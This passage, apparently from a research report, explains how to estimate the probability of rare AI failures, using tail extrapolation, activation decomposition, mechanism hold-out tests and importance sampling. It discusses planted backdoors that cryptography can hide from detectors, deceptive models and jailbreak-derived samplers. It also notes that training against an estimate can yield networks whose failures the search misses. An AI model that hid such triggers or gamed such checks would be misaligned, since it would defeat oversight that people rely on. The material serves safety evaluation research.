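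A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the probability of failure. If it wrongly rates some starting states as safe, however, the tester will rarely try them, and with a limited number of episodes the final estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random testing and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at worst doubles the amount of testing.

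Uesato and colleagues' measurements are evidence against skipping the predictor and extending a plot of failure rate against training time. The team compared 50 humanoid agents taken at regular intervals from training. Reliability went up and down from one agent to the next, so the last agent was not a dependable choice. The agents fell too rarely during training for it to keep reducing falls.

The same lesson probably applies to a learned estimator that reads a network's weights. Early versions of a network could supply many examples in which failures are common, and the estimator might learn from them which features of the weights go with risk. Those examples alone would not be enough to determine the probability of failure for a later, safer network.

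Later work has found other ways to use failures from a weaker related model. Pernice and Aranguri's method uses a deliberately weakened, abliterated copy in place of the earlier agent. Schwarzer and Niekum describe their 2025 project with Deshmukh, in which they changed the agent as well as the predictor. They trained agents to earn high rewards while behaving in ways that let a learned predictor estimate their performance from a few short trials.

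### Internal activations: extending the tail inside the network

The remaining approach requires neither a second model nor a score for every input. Wu and Hilton ran each of their small language models on 65,536 random prompts and recorded internal values that show how far the model usually is from giving the target token the highest logit.

The simpler of their two methods is the Gaussian logit difference. For each prompt, it subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit, and the event happens when the difference reaches zero. The method fits a normal distribution to these differences and calculates the probability of reaching zero. If the mean is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations away and the estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A standard deviation of 2.2 would give 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, so a 10% error in the standard deviation changes the estimate almost tenfold. If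 the real tail is heavier than a normal distribution's, the estimate is too low.

In practice, Wu and Hilton replaced the exact normal probability with a similar formula containing four adjustable constants, which they fitted to the labelled tokens.

Quadratic logit decomposition makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the distribution. It works on the model's final activation vector, a list of 512 numbers from which the last layer computes every logit:

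1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the n activation vectors.
2. Subtract their average and rescale them so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Call each result u.
3. Find the shortest vector u for which the target token wins, and take its direction as d. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the most likely way for the event to happen.
4. Split each u into a part a that lies along d and a part b that contains everything else.
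5. Treat a and b as independent, and combine every a with every b. This turns n real vectors into n² synthetic ones.
6. Report the fraction of synthetic vectors for which the target token wins.

Pairing every a with every b from 65,536 prompts gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the event needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴. On average, about 6.6 prompts will have the unusual a and 6.6 the unusual b, but probably none will have both. Recombining them gives about 43 synthetic positives, or 10⁻⁸ of all combinations, which is the right probability if the two parts are independent.

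For a fixed b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, because the winning condition is a set of linear inequalities. The program can therefore sort the values of a once and look up how many fall in each interval, instead of checking every combination. Running the model takes most of the computation, and the program reuses the same runs for every target token.

The gain depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the event. Wu and Hilton work this out for normally distributed parts. With an even split, estimating an event of probability p takes about p^(−1/2) prompts, or 32,000 for p = 10⁻⁹. If b counts twice as much as a, it takes p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only one part matters, it takes 1/p, the same as plain sampling. Because a covers only the direction d and b covers the other 511, an even split requires d to be exceptionally important.

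The table compares the two methods with the best constant guess by their average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight input distributions.

| Model | Constant guess | Gaussian logit difference | Quadratic logit decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 |

The Gaussian logit difference is barely better than a constant. Quadratic logit decomposition is clearly better, but its advantage shrinks from 0.80 on the smallest model to 0.46 on the largest. Wu and Hilton's squared errors between logarithms are easier to interpret, and on the four-layer model they correspond to typical errors of a factor of 14 for the constant, 12 for the Gaussian method, 9 for quadratic decomposition and 5 for the better of two importance samplers. All these figures include the correction fitted to labelled tokens, so the uncorrected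 estimates could be further off.

Results also varied with the type of prompt. On the four-layer model, quadratic decomposition scored 1.57 on random English words, compared with 2.70 for the constant. On strings of capitalised programming terms it scored 2.45, only slightly better than the constant's 2.49.

When Wu and Hilton gave quadratic decomposition many more prompts, it improved and then levelled off, still behind the importance samplers. They conclude that the independence assumption limits it, since enough samples would overcome an uneven split. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If extreme values of a and b in the direction that produces the event occur together more often than independence implies, the estimate is too low, and if they do so less often, it is too high.

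ARC remains interested in this approach because it does not have to find an input that triggers the event. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The existing methods are much narrower than this example suggests, because they apply only to one token chosen from one activation vector. Quadratic decomposition also relies on a simple winning condition, which a detector that reads a long answer does not supply.

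### Choosing an axis and testing it

| Axis | What the builder needs | Rarest or longest test | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A graded risk score for every input | 100 test queries to 90,000 | Often high; low if the test set lacks a risky kind of input |
| Alteration | A failure-prone partner for each model | Compliance about once in 100,000 rollouts, ranking only | High if the curve steepens near the original; low if it flattens |
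| Weaker systems | Records of earlier versions, and further runs of the final one | One failure in about 110,000 episodes | Predictor high; corrected estimate low if it misses risky states |
| Internal activations | Access to activations, and an event defined on them | 65,536 runs to probabilities of 10⁻⁹ | Low if the parts become extreme together |

The severity and activation methods are the easiest to apply to a training set of many networks, because they need only each network itself. The other two are better suited to a developer studying one model who already has its earlier or less safe versions.

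Whichever axis the builder chooses, they can test the extrapolation by hiding the labels of the rarest measurable events. With labels down to 10⁻⁵, for example, they can hide every label below 10⁻³, extrapolate from the rest and compare the results with the hidden labels. The split has to follow rarity because hiding labels at random would leave equally rare ones in the fit, and the test would then measure interpolation.

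The details differ by axis:

- For severity, score a large set of inputs, fit the line to a small random part of it, and forecast the top scores in the rest. Repeating this with new splits separates bias from luck.
- For alteration, fit the line using only mixtures that comply at least 10% of the time, then spend extra rollouts to measure the mixtures closer to the original.
- For weaker systems, train the predictor on the earlier agents and test it on later ones that still fail often enough to measure.
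- For activations, run quadratic decomposition with only 1,000 prompts, which give a million combinations, and compare it with labels between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

The builder should record the signed logarithm of the ratio of each estimate to its label. The average of these logarithms shows the bias, and their spread shows how far a single label can be trusted. A steady bias can be subtracted, but much of the error may remain. In Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, this correction cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of about six at most. It gave no way to predict which test sets would lack the risky kind of input.

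If a method extrapolates accurately from events with probability 10⁻³ to held-out events with probability 10⁻⁵, its trend holds over those two orders of magnitude. Using it at 10⁻⁹ assumes that the trend holds for four more. The builder cannot use held-out labels to detect a separate cause that operates only at probabilities lower than any measured.

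## Checking whether the rare event has a cause the common cases lack

If a rare event has a cause that the common cases lack, an extrapolated estimate can be hundreds of times too low even when the method passes every test on measured events. An estimator trained on the extrapolated labels then learns to ignore that cause.

### A trigger of two tokens

For example, a language model might read prompts of random tokens, each drawn independently from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the rare event might be that it ranks one target token first. If the logit gap (the target's logit minus the highest of the others) is normally distributed with mean −7 and standard deviation 1, the gap exceeds zero, and the target ranks first, with probability about 1.3 × 10⁻¹².

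Now suppose the model also contains a trigger. Whenever a prompt begins with two particular tokens in a particular order, the target wins by a wide margin. A random prompt begins that way with probability (1/50,000)², or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The trigger now accounts for almost all of the event's probability, so the estimate from the normal distribution is about 300 times too low. A sample of 65,536 prompts has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of including the trigger.

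The table gives the probability that the gap exceeds various thresholds.

| Threshold | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| −3 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| −2 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| −1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A builder who fits the curve at −4 and tests it at −3 or −2 will find near-perfect agreement. The columns differ noticeably only at probabilities of around one in a billion. With ten billion prompts, the builder would expect four wins where the normal distribution predicts almost none. However, a builder who can run that many prompts has less need to extrapolate.

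The error grows as the ordinary mechanism becomes rarer. If the mean gap were −5, the normal tail would have a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the trigger would add only 0.14% to it. If safety training then moved the mean to −7 without changing the trigger, the extrapolated estimate would fall by a factor of about 220,000, while the true probability would fall by a factor of about 700. As a model looks safer on ordinary inputs, more of its real failure probability comes from mechanisms that those inputs never set off.

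### The limit on sampling

The sample lacks the necessary information, so a better curve would not solve this problem. Suppose systems A and B behave identically except on an event that a random input triggers with probability p. If we run one of the systems on n random inputs and record its behavior, the chance that the record includes the event is at most np. If the event is absent, A and B would have produced the same record, so an estimator that uses only the record cannot determine which system produced it.

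This limits how often any such estimator can be right. Let A be the model without the trigger and B the model with it, and count an estimate as right if it is within a factor of ten of the truth. No single number is within a factor of ten of both 1.3 × 10⁻¹² and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the chances of being right about A and about B add up to at most 1 + np. With 65,536 samples, np is 0.000026, so an estimator that is nearly always right about A is nearly always wrong about B.

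The argument applies to any method that reads only samples, including counting, fitting a tail, and training a neural network on perfect labels for a million systems. Such a network could learn that half of all systems contain a trigger, but not which ones. Recording activations may not help. If the trigger acts through a neuron that outputs zero on every other input, that neuron's recorded activations look exactly like those of a neuron that does nothing.

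Choosing inputs deliberately helps only if the tester has some evidence about what the trigger is. Suppose the trigger is equally likely to be any of the 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and the model's behaviour on other prompts gives no hint. A tester who tries 65,536 different pairs then has the same one-in-38,000 chance of finding it.

### Reading the weights

A and B have different weights even when their samples match, so the argument doesn't apply to an estimator that reads the weights. Such an estimator might find a neuron that becomes active only when the first token is one particular word and the second is another, and trace its connection to the target's logit. Multiplying the two tokens' probabilities, 1/50,000 each, then gives the right answer without running the prompt. Hilton describes this as the difference between induction and deduction. Estimating from samples means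 assuming that whatever produced the observed outputs will also produce the rest, without identifying that cause, whereas a mechanistic estimate has to identify it.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where this check is easy. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the bits of its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the bits are random, an input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. An attacker who wants to change the tree's answer on only a tiny fraction of inputs has to involve a very deep leaf, which ordinary inputs rarely reach. The defender can therefore flag a suspicious input just by checking how deep its leaf is.

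Even logical formulas are harder to read than trees. Christiano and colleagues present an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula on n bits and an altered version that disagrees with it on exactly one input. In the altered version, every combination of inputs to each gate still occurs at least one time in eight. An analyst looking for gates in unusual states will find none, but rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a condition that holds with probability only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

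A dishonest trainer can do much better than that. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any input slightly and flip the classifier's answer. They give two kinds of construction:

- The first adds a digital signature check to any existing model. A tester who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered model and the original differ.
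- The second hides the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works for two training methods that start from random features, one of which produces networks with a single hidden layer. The company runs the normal algorithm on the normal data but secretly chooses the "random" starting numbers. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

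The second construction also limits rare-event estimators. An efficient estimator that gave noticeably different answers for the clean and backdoored networks would be a detector of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues rule out. So no efficient estimator can be right about both networks if their true probabilities differ substantially. This limit applies to a learned estimator even if its training labels are perfect, because a trained network is also an efficient algorithm.

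A defender who is given a suspicious input may still be unable to tell whether a function has been altered to behave differently on it. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game. The attacker picks an input distribution and a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and builds a second function that differs from the first on the trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which. If functions of that type are easy to learn from examples, the defender can win by learning several new copies from small samples, which probably miss the altered inputs, and comparing the copies' majority vote on the suspicious input with the given function's output. For general logic circuits of moderate size, however, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably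 better than a coin flip, under standard cryptographic assumptions. An estimator has a harder task because it isn't given the trigger.

These results concern deliberate concealment, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such constructions by chance. Christiano and colleagues still think it plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They suggest that access to the whole training process might help, since the original secret key would reveal the trigger in their construction.

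Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training could install the rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by rerunning the training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, and when it depended on a cryptographically hard key, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of triggers, and Kaneko notes that access to the model's weights does not provide representative ones. Someone estimating a rare event usually has no such examples, because sampling rarely produces positives.

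### Whether such estimates are possible at all

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), doubts that low probability estimation can work in general, even without an adversary. ARC recommends his criticisms to interested readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. In one of his examples, a chatbot is prompted with ten random dictionary words, and the task is to estimate how likely it is to write at least a hundred words ending in a particular death threat. A story could reach that ending in a huge number of ways, each unlikely, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the chatbot can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what is on the web.

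A second difficulty is that the event's probability can depend on correlations in the inputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, and the model's weights may contain no information about it.

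According to Matolcsi, ARC usually replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own information. If the model has learned the correlation, a good explanation of its weights should include it. Otherwise, the estimate doesn't need to include it either. Matolcsi finds this standard reasonable, but says that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what it means for a model to "know" such a probability. If "knowing" the probability means that a deceptive model uses that number in its planning, then extracting the number is a different problem, and pushing probability distributions through the network does not obviously help.

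The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that Matolcsi wrote before work on the "matching sampling principle" was well under way, and that his account lacks much of what ARC now considers central. Hilton states the principle as a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic algorithm can estimate it equally well. The reasoning is that sampling doesn't use the network's structure, so a method that does should do no worse. Hilton adds that someone may first have to point out the structure, and gives backdoors as the standard example. In a comment on Matolcsi's first post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that its answers in 2026 were much clearer and easier to falsify, though perhaps not more comforting.

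This answers only part of the objection. Matching sampling is a weak target for rare events when error is measured by squared error. In the two-token example, sampling 65,536 prompts has an expected squared error of 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, while always answering zero has a squared error of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. An algorithm could easily match sampling and still miss the trigger. Hilton's reported successes are also for networks with random weights, which contain no learned structure, and he expects trained networks to be much harder. ARC's executive director calls the wider programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

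Matolcsi's examples are a weaker objection to using estimation only to reject models. An event is at least as likely as any single way it can happen, so an estimator that finds the two-token trigger shows that the probability is at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, even if it misses many other ways. That lower bound is enough to reject a model. Matolcsi's objection still applies to approving a model, because approval requires confidence that the estimator hasn't missed any important way the event can happen.

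### A test on tropical cyclones

Weather forecasting provides a controlled test of how a trained network handles extremes missing from its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. The evidence is indirect for estimators that read whole networks, because a weather model predicts from one starting state, as an input-level predictor predicts from one input.

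The team trained three versions of the model, with five copies of each starting from different random weights. The first version was trained on all the data. For the second, the team removed every sample with very low air pressure in the tropics, which took out roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above and a quarter of the data. The third, a control, was trained with the same amount of data removed but with the strong cyclones kept.

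The full and control versions forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, with some tendency to underestimate their strength. The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the other two versions reached Category 5 pressure, while this version's forecasts never came close. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its scores for global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks were about the same as the others', so the usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the failure.

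Two further comparisons separate the effect of a storm's strength from the effect of its cause. The reduced training data still contained plenty of equally low pressures outside the tropics, but those came from storms that form when warm and cold air masses meet. Tropical cyclones get their energy from rising moist air, and the examples of those other storms did not help. The team also trained versions on data that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These did much better on that basin's Category 5 storms than the version trained without any strong cyclones, and for 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms they forecast about as well as the full version.

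The experiment also suggests that extrapolation can fail even within a single mechanism. Category 1 and 2 cyclones remained in every training set and presumably work much like stronger ones, yet the network could not extrapolate from them to Category 5. It needed examples with both the right mechanism and comparable strength, though they could come from another ocean.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) later reached the same conclusion about rain. In April 2024 a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where rainfall in the training data had never exceeded 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The researchers then briefly retrained GraphCast on data that capped rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm but left Dubai's history unchanged. The retrained model forecast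 only slightly more than 30 mm for Dubai, although it still got the winds and pressure right. GraphCast's original forecast had evidently depended on heavier storms in other places.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on a much larger scale. For 2020 they collected about 163,000 local heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records that went beyond anything in the training data. GraphCast and two other AI models generally beat a leading physics-based model on ordinary weather but did worse on these records at almost every forecast length. The more an event exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old extreme. The physics-based model had much less of this bias, which Zhang and colleagues think is probably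 because it calculates from equations of the atmosphere.

Some current AI models do forecast cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones improved forecasts in several respects. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model that forecast track, intensity and size as accurately as leading operational systems did a day or more later. The model's training data included a global database of past cyclones, so it did not undergo the test that FourCastNet failed.

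### Holding out whole mechanisms

A builder can copy the design of the cyclone experiment. Hiding the rarest labels tests whether a trend continues, and hiding a whole mechanism tests whether the estimator can cope with a new cause. For a learned estimator, the procedure is as follows:

1. Group the labelled instances by mechanism. If switching off a component of a network stops the event, that component belongs to the mechanism. Grouping is easiest when the builder has planted the mechanisms.
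2. Choose one mechanism and set aside some of its instances for testing.
3. Train one estimator with no instances of that mechanism at all, whether common or rare.
4. Train a control estimator that keeps the mechanism's remaining instances but loses an equal number of others with similar probabilities.
5. Compare the signed logarithmic errors of both estimators on the test instances, then repeat with the next mechanism.

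The control is needed because any estimator may get worse with less data. If the first estimator is typically 100 times too low and the control is within a factor of two, the missing mechanism caused the underestimate. The builder should report results for each mechanism separately, since an average over all instances could hide the failure, as the global weather scores did.

The events in this test need not be very rare. A single-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 fires on one prompt in 50,000, so ten million runs give about 200 positives, enough for a label with an error of about 7%. The builder can also remove a mechanism from only one network architecture or input distribution and leave it in the others, as the team did with ocean basins. A good result there would mean the estimator can apply what it learned about a mechanism in a new setting.

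For a method that extrapolates from samples of a single model, the equivalent test leaves out one kind of input. The builder might remove all role-play prompts from the test set, fit the tail to the rest, and make a forecast for a larger set that includes them. The limit on sampling implies that the method will fail if role-play sets off a mechanism that the other prompts don't. The test still shows how large the error can be for mechanisms the builder knows about.

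Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. An estimator that handles all 20 held-out mechanisms could still fail on up to about 15% of mechanisms, by the rule that zero failures in n trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. That figure assumes that future mechanisms resemble a random draw from the 20, which the builder chose because someone could think of them and produce them. The test also cannot cover a mechanism that someone has hidden cryptographically. An estimator that fails the test can still estimate the probability of failure through the mechanisms in its training data, but the builder should not present that number as an upper limit on the total.

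## Making labels by importance sampling

Importance sampling can label events that are far too rare for plain sampling. Its correction for the altered inputs makes the label exact on average, but a realistic number of runs captures only the failures that those inputs reach. If a network also fails in some other way, the label is usually too low, and its calculated error does not reflect the shortfall.

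### The reweighted estimate

Let f(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution D, and g(x) its probability under the proposal distribution. Let h(x) be 1 if the event happens on x and 0 otherwise. The wanted probability is

p = Σ f(x) h(x) = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from g. The builder therefore draws n inputs from g, runs the system on each, and computes the label

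Y = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), where w(x) = f(x)/g(x).

The ratio w is the *weight* of an input. If the proposal g makes an input 1,000 times as likely as D does, a positive on that input counts as a thousandth of a positive. Y is unbiased as long as g gives nonzero probability to every failing input that D can produce.

An unbiased label can still be far from p. Its variance is (E_g[w²h] − p²)/n, where E_g is an average over draws from g. One factor of w turns that average back into an average over D, so E_g[w²h] equals p × W, where W is the mean weight of failing inputs drawn from D. Dividing by p² gives

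(relative error)² = (W/p − 1)/n.

In plain sampling every weight is 1, so W is 1 and the formula gives the usual 100/p runs for a 10% error. A good proposal brings W down towards p by making failing inputs much more likely. But W is an average over all the ways the system fails under D, so a proposal that makes some of those failures rarer can have a huge W even if it produces many positives.

The error is zero when every draw has weight W = p. This happens if g samples only failing inputs, in their original proportions, so that g(x) = f(x)/p on failing inputs and 0 elsewhere. A single draw then gives the right label. But this formula contains p, so computing the weights requires already knowing p. A program that produces failing inputs in the right proportions doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives examples of the failure but not its probability.

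### One tail, then two

Suppose a network's output Z follows a standard normal distribution and the event is Z > 5, which has probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Take N(5, 1), a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, as the proposal. About half its draws are positives, and the weight of a draw z is

w(z) = e^(12.5 − 5z).

This is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at z = 5 and falls quickly beyond it. W/p is 6.68, so 1,000 draws give a relative error of √(5.68/1,000), or 7.5%. Plain sampling would need about 600 million runs for the same accuracy.

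Suppose the event also happens when Z < −4.5. That tail has probability 3.40 × 10⁻⁶, which raises the total to 3.68 × 10⁻⁶. A draw from N(5, 1) falls below −4.5 with probability about 10⁻²¹, so 1,000 draws will look the same as before. The label is still about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which is now 13 times too low, and the error calculated from the draws is still 7.5%.

| Event | Proposal | True probability | Typical label | Calculated error |
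|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z > 5 | N(5, 1) | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5% |
| Z > 5 or Z < −4.5 | N(5, 1) | 3.68 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5% |
| Z > 5 or Z < −4.5 | Half N(5, 1), half N(−4.5, 1) | 3.68 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7% |

The label in the second row is formally unbiased because rare, huge labels balance all the low ones. A draw below −4.5 would have a weight of more than 10¹⁵ and push the label above a trillion, which happens about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The true relative error is about two billion, but the builder would have to see one of these huge labels to find out.

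The third row shows that the second tail is easy to handle once it is known. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved that the problem in the second row is general. For the event Z > γ or Z < −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and a proposal centred on γ, the true error grows exponentially with γ. Unless the number of draws also grows exponentially, the label is almost always close to the probability of the upper tail alone, and its calculated error is small. They warn that standard methods for choosing a proposal automatically can have the same problem, because those methods are also fitted only to the failures already found.

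### What an estimator learns from such labels

Suppose a builder labels a million networks in this way, and half of them have the second tail. All the labels are near 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimator learns to output that number for every network. The second tail may be easy to detect from the weights of the networks that have it, but using that information would not reduce the estimator's training loss.

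Covert and colleagues' proof that unbiased labels recover the correct function doesn't help here, because it applies only in the limit of unlimited data. The chance that even one draw in the whole training set lands in the missed tail is less than one in a trillion, so the labels in any training set someone could collect are biased.

Testing the estimator on held-out networks labelled by the same method won't reveal the mistake. Its average Itakura–Saito loss against those labels would be about 0.003, which is nearly perfect, but its loss against the true probabilities would be 9.3 on the two-tailed networks.

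In practice, a search method will probably find the second failure in some networks and miss it in others. If it succeeds on a random 30% of the two-tailed networks, their average label is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 2.8 times too low. The result is worse if success depends on something visible in the weights. For example, if the search works well only on networks whose outputs change smoothly, the estimator will learn to rate smooth networks as more dangerous than jagged ones, when the real difference is how easily the search can find their failures. A developer who trains a model to lower this estimate may end up with a network that fails just as often, but in ways the search cannot find.

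### Losses for skewed labels

Even when the proposal reaches every kind of failure, the labels tend to be skewed. Most draws have small weights and a few have very large ones. A typical label misses the largest weights and is too low, while an occasional label includes one and is much too high. The average of the label Y is p, but the average of ln Y is below ln p.

For example, if ln Y is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and Y has mean p, an estimator trained with squared error between logarithms will settle at p × e^(−σ²/2).

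| σ | Standard deviation of Y, as a multiple of p | Share of labels below p | Where squared log error settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 60% | 0.88p |
| 1 | 1.3 | 69% | 0.61p |
| 2 | 7.3 | 84% | 0.14p |
| 3 | 90 | 93% | 0.01p |

When labels are accurate, squared log error lowers the result by roughly half the squared relative error of the labels. That is about 0.3% for labels with a 7.5% error and about 4% for labels with a 30% error, which is acceptable. For noisier labels, the training form of the Itakura–Saito loss is a better choice because it has no such bias, however skewed the labels are. Labels of zero require the small constant ε.

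The right loss removes the bias but leaves the noise. At σ = 2, it takes about 5,400 labels from similar networks to bring their average within 10% of p, and at σ = 3 about 810,000. Several common ways of reducing this noise bring the bias back:

- Capping the largest weights removes exactly the draws that balance the many low labels.
- Giving more influence to labels with a small calculated error favours low labels, because a set of draws that missed the large weights looks both low and precise.
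- Stopping as soon as the calculated error is small enough has the same effect. It is safer to choose n from a trial run and then make the label from fresh draws.
- Averaging the logarithms of several labels for one network lowers the result. The builder should average the labels themselves.

### Checking the labels

The usual diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, (Σ wh)²/Σ (wh)², with both sums over the draws. It is the number of equally weighted positives that would be as informative as the unequally weighted ones. The 1,000 draws from N(5, 1) have an effective sample size of about 150. A value below ten or so means a few draws determine the label, and the builder should improve the proposal or draw more.

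The effective sample size is calculated using only the sampled positives, so it can be high even when the proposal has missed some kinds of failure. Here it is about 150 with or without the second tail.

Another check is to average the weights of all the draws, including the negatives. The average should be 1, and a lower value roughly measures how much of D the draws have covered. For 1,000 draws from N(5, 1) it is usually below 0.1, which is harmless when the only failures are above 5. But to rule out a missed region as probable as the label, the draws would have to cover all of D except a few parts in ten million, which is no easier than measuring the event by plain sampling.

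Mixing some draws from D into the proposal limits the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If a tenth of the draws come from D, no weight can exceed 10, and the label's variance is at most about ten times that of plain sampling. But in the two-tailed example, only 100 of the 1,000 draws would come from D, and there is only a 0.03% chance of any of them landing in the missed tail.

Better evidence comes from outside the original draws. The builder can make a second label with a proposal found by a different search method. Missing a failure lowers a label. If the two labels differ by more than their errors and the higher one has a good effective sample size, the search behind the lower one almost certainly missed a failure. The builder can also plant a known failure in some networks and count how often the search finds it, or compare the method with plain sampling on more common events. Passing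 all these checks does not prove that the search found every failure.

Arief and colleagues suggest making labels that err on the high side. Their method assumes that if an input causes failure, any input that is more extreme in every coordinate does too. It tests a sample of inputs, trains a classifier to mark out the failure region, and widens that region until every input outside it is provably safe. An input is provably safe if another input, at least as extreme in every coordinate, has tested safe. Importance sampling on the widened region gives an upper bound on p, which is loose if the classifier is poor. The assumption may suit a driving test with measurable hazards, but it doesn't suit prompts, because their tokens have no order from less to more extreme.

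### Two gradient-guided samplers

For language models, it is hard to find prompts that trigger the event while still being able to calculate their weights. Wu and Hilton built two samplers that use the gradient of the target token's logit, which approximates how the logit would change if the token at a given position were replaced.

The independent-token gradient method adjusts the probability of each token at each position separately. Write fᵢ(v) for the original probability of token v at position i, and sᵢ(v) for its average gradient score there. The proposal is

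gᵢ(v) ∝ fᵢ(v) × e^(sᵢ(v)/T),

where the temperature T sets the strength of the change. The scores depend on which prompts the program is drawing, and the prompts depend on the scores, so the program works in rounds:

1. Start with all scores at zero, which makes the proposal equal to D.
2. Draw 256 prompts from the current proposal, and record the positives and their weights.
3. Compute the gradients on those prompts and blend them into a running average that favours recent rounds.
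4. Build a new proposal from the updated scores and repeat, for 256 rounds in all.

The label is the average of the estimates from all rounds. It is unbiased because each round's proposal is fixed before that round's prompts are drawn. The weights are easy to compute because a prompt's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

This method can't represent a failure that depends on a combination of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens match. No token is better than another at either position by itself, so the scores give no useful guidance.

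Their Metropolis–Hastings method scores the whole prompt by its target logit M(x):

g(x) ∝ f(x) × e^(M(x)/T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the program takes a random walk through prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes each prompt's long-run frequency proportional to g(x). Wu and Hilton adapted the suggestion step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the weights of its prompts can be computed.

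The formula for g leaves out a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The program estimates this constant from the walk itself, which turns the label into a weighted fraction:

Y = Σ e^(−M(xᵢ)/T) h(xᵢ) / Σ e^(−M(xᵢ)/T).

(The pseudocode in the paper's appendix inverts this weight.) This label is no longer exactly unbiased. It is too low if the walk never reaches some kind of failure, and too high if the walk gets stuck among failing prompts and rarely visits ordinary ones, because the denominator is then too small. A walk that visited only failing prompts would give a label of exactly 1. Wu and Hilton found that how they estimated the constant made little difference, and that most of the error came from other steps.

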